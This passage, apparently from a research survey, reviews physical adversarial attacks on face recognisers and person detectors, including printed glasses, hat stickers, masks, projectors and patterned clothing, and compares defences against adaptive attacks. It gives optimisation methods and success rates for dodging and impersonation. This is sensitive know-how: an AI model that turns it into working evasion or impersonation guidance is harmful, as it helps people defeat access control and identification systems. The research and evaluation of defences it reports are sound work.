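To dodge recognition, the attacker instead maximises the loss for their own class. The last two terms penalise abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

A single pattern had to work on every photograph in $X$, a set of 30 to 50 pictures of the wearer without glasses. At every step the researchers also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. A full run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop. They printed the result on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents, cut it out and stuck it to a real pair of glasses.

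Three of the authors wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each sat for four sessions with frames, one for each goal on each network, and each session again produced 30 to 50 photographs.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
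|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The frames made the network label Wearer A, a 41-year-old white man, as the actress Milla Jovovich, so they could outweigh features that a person would notice at once. But success depended heavily on who was imitating whom. The researchers had drawn the targets at random, and the attack rarely succeeded for two of the six.

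The last column counts an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeds 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger one. At those thresholds, both networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of one in six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the two weakest impersonations never succeeded once the threshold was applied. The dodging rates have no threshold, and adding one could only raise them, because the system would then also reject some faces it had labelled correctly.

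Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network in a single picture with the standard frames. He was the only one of the network's ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him. He dodged it in 80% of pictures with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture, and he also needed the larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen.

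The study has no session in which people wore plain or randomly coloured frames. This weakens the dodging results, because any unfamiliar glasses might confuse a network trained on so few photographs. Sharif and colleagues found some evidence of this when they pasted randomly coloured glasses into stored photographs and sent them to Face++, a commercial recognition service, which immediately misidentified several faces. The successful impersonations are better evidence that the pattern matters, since random colours would be unlikely to get one man identified as John Malkovich in every photograph.

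They also impersonated chosen people on Face++ without access to its network, but only in stored images. The service had been trained to recognize the same ten people as the smaller network, and each of the four attacker-target pairs they tried took an average of between 25 and 134 queries. In 2019, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a network to generate frames instead of searching for a single pattern. Their paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, reported that these frames were more robust and less conspicuous.

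### A paper sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko wanted to attack a stronger recogniser with something simpler to make than cut-out frames. They printed a rectangular colour sticker, put it on the front of a knitted hat and tried to stop ArcFace from recognising the wearer.

A sticker on a hat curves around the forehead and tilts backwards. They modelled the curve as a parabola, $z=a\,x'^2$, where $x'$ is a point's sideways distance from the middle of the sticker after bending and $z$ is its distance from the original plane. Paper bends but does not stretch, so a point must stay equally far from the middle when measured along the paper. If that distance is $x$, then

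$$|x|=a\left(|x'|\sqrt{x'^2+\frac{1}{4a^2}}+\frac{1}{4a^2}\ln\frac{|x'|+\sqrt{x'^2+\frac{1}{4a^2}}}{\frac{1}{2a}}\right)$$

With $a=0.5$, for example, a point 1.15 units from the middle of the flat sticker ends up 1 unit to the side and 0.5 units back. (The paper swaps $x$ and $x'$, which would make the sticker wider when it bends.) A 3D rotation then adds the backward tilt.

The method pastes the bent sticker into a photograph of the wearer, aligns the face and shrinks the result to ArcFace's 112 by 112 pixels. Pasting before shrinking matters, because shrinking blends the edge of the sticker with the pixels around it, as it would in a real photograph. The curve, tilt, position and alignment all vary slightly from one copy to the next, and the optimisation averages over a batch of copies to minimise

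$$\mathcal L=\cos(e_x,e_a)+\lambda\,TV(x)$$

Here $e_x$ is the embedding of the face with the sticker, $e_a$ is the stored embedding of the same person, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Komkov and Petiushko left out the printability penalty because it made no difference in their experiments.

When Komkov and Petiushko let the sticker move during the optimisation, it always moved down towards the eyes, so the wearers pulled their hats down as far as they would go. Many of the finished patterns look like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko cite research on human vision that ranks eyebrows as the most important feature for recognising a face, and suggest that the sticker supplies a false pair. That is only a guess, but it fits the sticker's movement towards the eyes.

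Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with their own sticker. Each person was compared with a photograph of themselves in the same hat without the sticker, so the hat itself cannot explain the difference. The sticker lowered the wearer's measured similarity to themselves by more than 0.5 for all but two people, both children under ten whose similarity was lower to begin with. Only one person's similarity was above 0.2 with the sticker on. Almost all the wearers then resembled someone among 1,000 strangers in a public dataset more than themselves, although the attack had not aimed at that.

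Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because thresholds vary so much. But 0.2 is below the lowest threshold they cite, 0.328, so at least nine of the ten stickers would have worked at any of those thresholds.

Komkov and Petiushko then reused the same stickers to photograph four of the ten people in 11 more conditions, eight with the head turned or tilted and three with different lighting, each with and without the sticker. Similarity to the wearer rose somewhat, but the attack still worked. It worked best when the head leaned forward, which shows the camera more of the sticker, and weakened gradually as the head tilted up. They call this test set "crucially small" and claim only that the attack seems robust as long as the sticker stays visible.

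The same photographs also lowered similarity on other public recognisers with different structures and training data, though by less than on ArcFace. These other recognisers all came from one collection of models, and none was a commercial product.

### One pattern for many faces

The glasses and hat stickers were each tailored to one wearer. Zolfi and colleagues wanted a single printed face mask that would hide anyone who wore it, at a time when the pandemic had made masks common. They computed its pattern on 500 photographs of 100 people, lowering the average similarity between each masked face and the same person's stored embedding. For each photograph, software estimated the face's 3D shape and fitted the mask to it, with small random changes in position, contrast and brightness. In tests on stored images, the mask reduced similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1, and a mask tailored to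 one person reduced it by only about 0.1 more.

For the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked down a corridor past a surveillance camera, once in each mask and once without one. The system used the same version of ArcFace that was used in the optimisation, with a threshold of 0.38, chosen to accept 1% of strangers. Half of the pictures used to make the stored embeddings showed the person with an ordinary mask added digitally, so the embeddings allowed for masks.

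| Worn | Frames in which the system recognised the person |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.85% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

These controls divide the effect into three roughly equal parts. Covering the mouth and nose accounts for about 22 percentage points, showing somebody else's mouth and nose for another 22 to 25, and the optimised pattern for the remaining 23 to 25. The adversarial pattern looks rather like a face.

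Zolfi and colleagues also counted how many people the system identified, which required recognising a person in seven of any ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, and at least 25 when they wore each of the four non-adversarial masks. The masks showing another face kept the system from recognising the wearer in about 70% of frames, but they hid few people for a whole walk. The adversarial mask had a similar effect when the researchers ran the footage through recognisers they had not used to optimise it.

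A forehead patch from 2025 needs even less access to the recogniser. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues designed it using only ArcFace's similarity scores, not its gradients. Their search starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random grey blobs at a time and keeps whichever lowers the score most. It takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors. A frame counted as a success if the recogniser scored a stranger from a public dataset as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own ten reference photographs.

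ArcFace made this mistake in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the dataset and the light. FaceNet, an older recogniser that the search had never queried, made it in 92% to 99%. The pattern can't be credited with all of FaceNet's errors, because in stored images a strip of an unrelated person's forehead defeated FaceNet 68.2% of the time. The ArcFace results are more convincing evidence for the pattern, since in stored images the optimised patch defeated ArcFace 80.7% of the time and the forehead strip only 5.7%. Nobody wore a forehead strip, or a plain grey one, in the physical test.

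Face paint has worked less well for attackers. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) optimised the width, angle and colours of simple stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on a face in five to ten minutes. They tested ten recognisers on 1,120 pictures of 20 people, taken from five angles and at two distances. Without paint, the recognisers correctly matched two pictures of the same person 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the best optimised pattern lowered it to 80.2%.

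Accuracy varied widely between recognisers. With the most effective pattern, it fell to 55.3% and 48.7% for two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for five of the ten recognisers, including all three transformer-based ones. The simulation greatly overstated the attack's effect. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to paint the same pattern onto stored photographs, average accuracy was only 26.2%. The photographs in the physical test were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easier than it would be on a street.

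Several participants also told the researchers that they could not unlock their own phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a phone uses a strict threshold, so a moderate fall in similarity is enough to keep it locked. They do not say how many people tried or whether the random pattern had the same effect. Face ID uses infrared light, and *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) points out that patterns designed for visible light transfer poorly to infrared recognisers. The paint itself may have caused the failures, rather than the optimised colours.

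### Commercial recognisers

As with the cars, someone attacking a commercial recogniser does not know its network and usually does not know its threshold. Many products also check for spoofing, where the camera is shown a photograph or a mask instead of a live face. Research on physical face attacks still lacks tests across different systems and thresholds, according to *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Yu and Zhao.

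In the largest such test among these studies, from 2023, Yang and colleagues 3D-printed a coloured piece that covers the area around the eyes and nose, and used it for impersonation. Unlike a sticker, which a depth sensor registers as flat, the printed piece has the shape of a face. They described the piece with the few numbers that a standard statistical model uses for the shape and colouring of faces, and optimised those instead of thousands of separate points. This kept the result face-like and helped the attack transfer to other face recognition models.

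The researchers tested 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On commercial recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, the attack raised the average similarity to the victim from 8–24 out of 100 to 75–84. Four commercial anti-spoofing services accepted the attackers in 41 to 48 of the 50 cases. The researchers also tested four complete products, two phones and two access-control systems, whose makers they do not name. The attack succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one product and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attempts on the other three.

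Part of this success may come from ordinary disguise. In stored images, the attack fooled one commercial service in 41.5% of cases when the optimisation started from the attacker's own face, and in 84.75% when it started from the victim's face, turned to match the attacker's pose. The finished piece therefore probably contains much of the victim's eyes and nose. The main experiments did not test a print of those features without any optimisation, which would have shown how much the adversarial part adds.

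Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tried dodging on a commercial face-recognition camera, again unnamed. The person held a smartphone near their mouth that displayed an adversarial pattern. The team computed the pattern on three public recognisers at once, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and relied on it transferring to the camera. They optimised it at a higher resolution for the phone's screen, using a filter to shrink it at each step because those networks accept only small pictures.

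Five volunteers each tried five patterns per method, five times each, which makes 125 trials for every method.

| Pattern on the phone | Camera failed to name the person | Similarity on Face++ |
|---|---|---|
| New method, with smoothing | 56% | 0.755 |
| New method, without smoothing | 48% | 0.777 |
| Zolfi and colleagues' mask method | 28% | 0.784 |
| Two other earlier methods | 24% each | 0.787 and 0.804 |

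Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a bright screen makes the penalty on abrupt colour changes unnecessary, but their pattern worked better on camera with the penalty than without it. The differences on Face++ are small, and without a threshold they do not show whether the service would have rejected anyone. The researchers report that a black, white or random screen did not prevent recognition, but they give no counts for these controls.

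Even a 56% success rate has limited use at a door, where an enrolled person who dodges recognition only locks themselves out. Dodging would matter more with a camera searching a crowd for known faces, but holding a phone against the mouth the whole time would be conspicuous, and a single recognised frame might be enough to identify the person.

Projected light leaves nothing on the face to find or remove. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a portable projector to impersonate people to public models and commercial systems. They report that similarity scores fell by only 14% on average between the digital version of the attack and the physical one. This loss is small compared with that of the painted patterns, perhaps because the attacker can adjust a projector to the camera but cannot adjust paint once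 it is applied. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) also model how skin reflects the projected light and how the camera processes the picture. They argue that a projector can switch between targets and, unlike a mask, does not cover the face, which anti-spoofing checks often detect.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) moves the pattern off the face by using Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden picture so that the picture seems to float in front of the audience. In the attack, the reflection appears between the face and the camera, so the camera records a blend of two people. With consumer electronics, the attack achieved impersonation on all five recognisers tested, at varying rates, and also passed checks for spoofing and for blended photographs. All five were open-source models, so the result does not yet extend to commercial products.

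## What the attacks achieve against defended models

Nearly all the success rates so far come from models with no defence. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their camouflage tiles on ten undefended person detectors, the newest released in 2026. How much a defence helps depends largely on whether the attacker knows about it and can compute a new pattern against it. Researchers call such an attack adaptive.

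### Training a classifier on pasted rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested the same defences on face and road sign classifiers. They added adversarial eyeglass frames and RP2's stop sign stickers digitally to stored images, without printing them. The face classifier chose among ten people, and the sign classifier had the same design as LISA-CNN. The attacker had white-box access to the network, and any wrong label counted as a success.

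They began with two established defences. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images while it learns:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training finds the change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss most, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives the right label $y$. The change can alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$, usually 4 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Randomised smoothing instead makes 1,000 copies of the image, adds random noise to each and outputs the most common label, which a small change to the image rarely alters.

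Adversarial training and smoothing both gave little protection against the adversarial glasses. The most robust adversarially trained network recognised fewer than 40% of the faces under a strong attack, and fewer than 70% even without an attack. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% against fairly weak attacks.

Both defences had prepared the network for a different kind of attack. When every pixel could change by up to 8, one of the adversarially trained face networks still identified 73.6% of faces correctly, while the undefended network identified none. But the glasses change only a small share of the pixels, and by much larger amounts.

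Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore kept adversarial training but replaced the tiny changes with a rectangle. For each training image, the method slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture to find where it raises the loss most. It then optimises the rectangle's colours at that position and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The rectangle covers about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tries only those.

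| Sign classifier | All road signs, no attack | Stop signs, no stickers | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.69% | 100% | 25% |
| Trained on tiny pixel changes | 96.95% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Trained on rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Trained on rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 100% | 84% |

The full search gave the best protection, but it raised errors on ordinary road signs from 1.3% to 7.5%, a high rate for a car that reads signs constantly. The sticker test used only 40 stop signs, and the attacker kept RP2's sticker layout for every network, although a retrained network may be vulnerable to stickers placed elsewhere.

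On faces, rectangle training did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and it worked far better against the glasses than the two older defences. When the researchers pasted a square patch covering 10% of the image onto the faces, the undefended network was right 41.2% of the time and the network trained on rectangles 97.8%. The rectangle-trained network remained accurate with patches covering 15% of the image, but its accuracy fell to 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. The network trained on tiny changes did worse than the undefended one, with 48.3% accuracy against a 5% patch compared with 80.7%.

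*FACESEC* (2021) found a similar limit. Rectangle training kept one face classifier more than 70% accurate against stickers and eyeglass frames but left it very vulnerable to adversarial face masks. The masks succeeded over 70% of the time against four of five classifiers retrained this way. All of these classifiers choose from a fixed list of people, so the results may not carry over to recognisers that compare embeddings.

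### Erasing the patch, filtering the image or retraining the detector

There are three main types of defence for person detectors. The first tries to locate the patch and erase it before the image reaches the detector. SAC uses a second network to outline the patch, and NAPGuard uses one to draw a box around it. The second type filters the image or the detector's internal features without needing to recognise a patch. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and feature norm clipping (FNC) caps unusually strong signals inside the detector. The third type, adversarial training, changes the detector itself.

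The first two families appear to work well against an attacker who ignores them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) computed 94 patches on 11 undefended detectors and tested 11 defences against them. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7%. Three defences raised it to about 76%: NAPGuard; PAD, which segments the image to find the patch; and NutNet, which uses a model of what ordinary images look like. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow to protect a moving car, while NutNet takes about 70 milliseconds.

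Some of this protection depends on the kind of image. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that on high-resolution driving photographs, PAD often missed the patch or mistook buildings behind a pedestrian for one. NAPGuard's precision in locating patches was about half its precision on INRIA. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD also mistook people for patches and erased them, which helps an attacker who wants the detector to miss those people.

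Erasers that learn from examples can also fail on a pattern they have not seen. With SAC, average precision was only 4.2% against the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. It rose to 71.3% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include that pattern. The same retraining raised average precision with Ad-YOLO, another patch finder, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

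Adaptive attacks are a harder test. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, recomputed the KU Leuven patch against several of these defences on Faster R-CNN. The table sets their average precision figures beside those of Zheng and colleagues for the same detector:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it (Zheng and colleagues) | Attacker aware of it (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
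| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |

The two studies used different patches, so small gaps mean little, but the drops for NAPGuard and LGS are too large to dismiss. The detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. The performance of Jedi, which looks for areas of high entropy (irregular pixel values) and fills them in, dropped only slightly. Zheng and colleagues also found Jedi fairly robust, and suggest that patches without such irregularity are weaker.

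The two studies reached different conclusions about SAC, which Zheng and colleagues found easy to bypass. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better-designed one, which also makes PAD's good result against adaptive attacks hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute that result to the complexity of PAD's segmentation model, which makes useful gradients difficult to obtain. This hinders gradient-based searches for an adversarial pattern, but a pattern that defeats PAD may still exist.

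Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because they come with a proof that no patch within strict, stated limits can succeed. These limits usually fix the size and number of patches in advance. ObjectSeeker, one of two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, has to check every possible patch location, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. With a single patch, YOLO v3's average precision was 69.2% under ObjectSeeker and 87.4% under NutNet, which has no such proof. Zheng and colleagues left patterned clothing to future work.

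### One outfit against nine defences

Clothing is a bigger problem for these defences because it covers so much of the body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) first tested the effect of size alone, using the KU Leuven method against a Faster R-CNN protected by FNC. At the usual patch size, average precision stayed above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. A patch 1.5 times as wide and high removed the whole benefit of FNC when it was computed against that defence. A patch of the same larger size computed without accounting for FNC still left average precision above 60%, so the extra size helped mainly attackers who knew about the defence.

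The researchers then optimised a shirt and trousers on a 3D figure against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one with FNC and one adversarially trained on tiny pixel changes. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle. The success rates below are for this outfit and for another they had optimised against only the undefended detector.

| Defence | What it does | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for three detectors |
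|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on tiny pixel changes | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Masks areas of high entropy and abrupt change | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Puts a trained frame around the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Damps abrupt changes | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Fills in areas of high entropy | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Clips odd features in suspected patches | 92.2% | 94.5% |
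| SAC | Outlines and erases the patch | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Boxes and removes the patch | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Caps strong features | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The outfit defeated seven defences that were not used in designing it. The paper attributes this to the defences' designers focusing on small patches and paying too little attention to size. This explanation fits SAC and NAPGuard best. For every outfit in the study, the attack succeeded exactly as often against them as against the undefended detector, so they probably did not detect the clothes as a patch.

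The explanation fits adversarial training less well, because the adversarially trained detector had trained on faint changes across whole images and never on patches. Adversarial training was also the best defence in the test, and clothes made for the undefended detector almost never fooled the detector trained this way. But an outfit computed against that detector alone succeeded 76.6% of the time.

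These rates probably overstate how well the clothes hid their wearers, because the study used the same lenient overlap rule as the AdvTexture tests. But the study applied that rule to every defence, so it does not explain why the outfit designed for three detectors did so much better against adversarial training than the one designed without it.

### Patches combined with faint changes

If training on tiny changes helps against clothes and training on rectangles helps against stickers, a detector might benefit from both. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's method is too slow for this, because it searches for a position and then optimises the colours separately for each object. Li and colleagues calculate that one training step on a picture of ten people, with 30 candidate positions and 30 optimisation steps for each person, would need 600 passes through the network.

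Their method, PBCAT, needs one pass. It puts a square patch at a random place inside an object's box and divides it into 64 pieces. It keeps the 32 pieces with the largest average gradients, since changes there affect the loss most, and adds a faint change to the entire image:

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\;x)+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $\delta_p$ is the patch, the mask $M$ removes the unused pieces, and $\delta_g$ is the faint change, at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector learns to find objects despite both.

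Li and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks on stored and rendered images. These are the average precision figures for Faster R-CNN:

| Training | KU Leuven patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint changes only (an earlier method) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faint changes and whole patches | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
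| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone was useless, even against a patch. Adding whole patches to the faint changes helped against the KU Leuven patch but seems to have weakened the defense against adversarial clothes, so PBCAT's gain against clothes comes largely from using gradients to choose the pieces. When Li and colleagues chose half the pieces at random, average precision against AdvTexture was only 14.2%.

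PBCAT lowered average precision on unaltered INRIA photographs only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than the earlier method. On other detectors, the protection varied with the attack. FCOS, a one-stage detector, had an average precision of 55.1% against AdvTexture and 26% against AdvCaT, while the transformer-based DN-DETR had 16.8% and 56.8%. Li and colleagues did not train a YOLO detector because the method starts from an adversarially trained feature network, and none was available for YOLO.

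### Blurring what stands out

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined a filter with adversarial training. Their filter uses a wavelet transform, which measures how sharply brightness varies at different scales. At the finest scale it takes each block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes

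$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

All three values are zero for a block of uniform brightness. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.4 and the right ones 0.6, $D^h$ is 0.2 and the other two are zero. The filter combines the three values into one strength, averages it over neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the result exceeds 0.17. It repeats this at two coarser scales, with the threshold doubling each time. The coarse scales can blur a distant person entirely, so the detector runs on four versions of the image, one of them unfiltered, and merges the resulting boxes.

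An attacker can try to stay below the wavelet threshold with a low-contrast pattern. Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to handle such patterns, arguing that weak wavelet values imply small pixel changes. But they proved only the converse, that small pixel changes give weak wavelet values. A large but even change of colour is a counterexample to their argument, because its wavelet values are zero away from the edges. Both parts of the defence may therefore miss such a change.

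Their experiments fill part of that gap with three adaptive attacks: one followed the gradient through the filter and the detector, another also penalised strong wavelet values, and the third restricted the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. Against the KU Leuven patch, the filter and adversarial training together kept average precision at 88% or more in all three cases. Average precision was 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT, compared with 29.1% and 39.6% for adversarial training alone. With the filter on an ordinary detector, it was only 15.9% and 4.7%, so the filter is not an adequate defence by itself.

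Average precision on unaltered INRIA photographs stayed at about 96%. On the 80 categories of COCO, under a stricter measure, it fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. The full defence also makes the detector 2.5 times slower. Adversarial training reduced precision more for YOLO v8, whose average precision on unaltered INRIA photographs was 66.3% before the researchers added the filter and 64.7% with it.

### Attackers who know the defence

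Both new defences hold up better against an informed attacker than the erasers and filters did, but they were tested against restricted clothing patterns. AdvTexture has to repeat across the cloth, and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. The outfit that defeated nine defences had neither restriction. Such restrictions make an attack much weaker. Faster R-CNN trained on faint changes kept an average precision of about 30% against AdvTexture and 40% against AdvCaT, but only 6% against an unrestricted texture computed for it. The papers on PBCAT and the spectral defence report no tests against such a texture. Wei Zhang and colleagues write that no unconstrained texture attack exists, although Zhang also led the study of the nine defences.

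The evidence from real clothes is even weaker. Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and it detected the wearers in most frames. Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on 12 such videos and reported an average precision of 100%. But the clothes in Zhang's videos were designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, and adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, so the test could hardly measure what the filter adds.

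Printing and filming usually weaken an attack, so Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough. But a defence that outperforms others in digital tests may not keep its advantage in physical ones. In the study of nine defences, Jedi did best against the outfit in simulation for three detectors, but only fifth best when the actors wore it.

An independent test would also help, because Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the AdvTexture and AdvCaT attacks, the study of nine defences, and the PBCAT and spectral defences. On present evidence, adversarial training protects well against clothes made for an undefended detector. When the attacker has the defended model, detectors defended by PBCAT or the spectral defence still detect many people in simulation, but neither team had real clothes made to defeat its own defence.

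## How attacks on signs and pedestrians compare with attacks on faces

Researchers designed the patterns printed on stickers, clothes and eyeglass frames in much the same way, by adjusting each pattern until a model's scores changed as intended. But a sign detector looks for any stop sign and a person detector for any person, while a face recogniser has to tell one person from all the others. The table shows how the four targets differ and how researchers have usually tested them.

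| | Sign classifier | Sign detector | Person detector | Face recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model outputs | One label for a cropped sign | Boxes, each with a label and a confidence | Boxes, each with a label and a confidence | An embedding to compare with stored ones, or a name from a fixed list |
| What counts as success | A wrong label, often a chosen one | No box for the sign, a wrong label, or a sign that isn't there | No box for the person, or none that fits well | The wearer's own name disappears, or a chosen name appears |
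| How much the target varies | Hardly, apart from view, light and wear | Hardly, but its surroundings vary | A great deal | Little for one person, a great deal between people |
| One pattern for every member? | Probably, since signs of one type are near copies | Probably, for the same reason | Largely | Sometimes for dodging, rarely for impersonation |
| Surface | Flat | Flat | Stiff board or moving cloth | Curved, moving face or something worn on it |
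| Distance and angle in tests | 1.5 to 12 metres, up to 60 degrees; drives from 76 metres | Mostly up to 25 metres and 60 degrees; drives from about 60 metres | Mostly under 7 metres; all sides for full garments | Mostly close and nearly frontal; some walks towards a camera |
| Who carries the pattern | Nobody, since it stays on the sign | Nobody, since it stays on the sign | The person who wants to be missed | The person who wants to be misidentified |
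| Unit of success | Photograph or video frame | Photograph, frame or whole approach | Person in a stored image, frame or whole video | Photograph, frame, attacker–victim pair or whole walk |

### Category and identity

A pattern that hides a stop sign doesn't depend on which stop sign it is, but whether a pattern changes how a system identifies someone depends on whose photographs the system has stored. Sharif and colleagues had to train networks to recognise three of the researchers before they could test dodging, because a network that hasn't been trained on the wearer gets the name wrong with or without the glasses. An impersonation pattern also becomes useless if an administrator deletes the victim's record.

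Attacks on pedestrian recognition can target identity, as attacks on faces do. Person re-identification systems match pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* treats them as a main target alongside classifiers and detectors. A printed shirt attacks identity if it stops such a system from matching its wearer across two cameras, whereas a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector attacks the category "person".

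Some attacks on faces also target a category rather than an individual. Hiding from a face detector resembles hiding from a person detector, because it doesn't matter whose face it is, and checking whether the attack worked doesn't require a stored photograph. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Viola-Jones, then the most popular face detector, and treated this as a separate problem from dodging. Earlier attempts to avoid face detection used heavy make-up, or glasses with infrared lights that add noise to the camera's picture.

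Evading face detection is easily confused with evading face recognition, because a system that finds no face can't identify anyone either. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes dodging as making faces "undetectable", but its formula compares embeddings, which a system normally computes only after it has found a face. The difference matters in practice for impersonation, where the pattern has to leave the face detectable because the system can't match a face to someone else if the detector misses it.

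### Where a single face falls between a stop sign and a crowd

Thys and colleagues wrote that earlier attacks had targeted classes with almost no variety, such as stop signs, whereas people vary a great deal. Pictures of signs vary more than the signs themselves, however, because a sign may be faded, tilted or half in shadow. Lighting was one of the main obstacles to the patches in the REAP simulation.

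The variety of people also matters less to an intruder than it did to Thys and colleagues, who needed photographs of many people because they wanted one patch that would work for everybody. An intruder has to hide only one person, and can choose the clothes in advance and compute the pattern using pictures of themselves. The variety still affects the detector, which has learned to recognise people in many poses and from partial views.

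As a target, a single face is much more like a stop sign than like people in general. Its features keep roughly the same shape and arrangement, and the attacker can photograph it as often as needed. Sharif and colleagues used 30 to 50 pictures of each wearer, about as many as the 34 photographs used to make the RP2 posters. The recogniser's alignment and training reduce the variation further. But a face changes with expression and age, and its surface is curved and moves.

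Once several people share a pattern, the variety between them matters. For *FACESEC*, researchers digitally added eyeglass frames to photographs and attacked classifiers that chose among 100 people. They computed one pattern for each group of faces and measured how often it made the classifier misidentify them:

| Network | Frames for 1 face | Shared by 5 | Shared by 10 | Shared by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
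| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| VGGFace | 99% | 91% | 52% | 23% |
| ArcFace, largest version | 98% | 71% | 19% | 2% |

The researchers tested each pattern on the same photographs they had used to compute it, so unfamiliar faces can't explain the drop. One small pattern can't easily stop a system from matching 20 faces to 20 different names. Hiding people from a detector is easier in this respect, because the pattern lowers the same kind of score whoever wears it. The KU Leuven patch worked on photographs that weren't used to optimise it.

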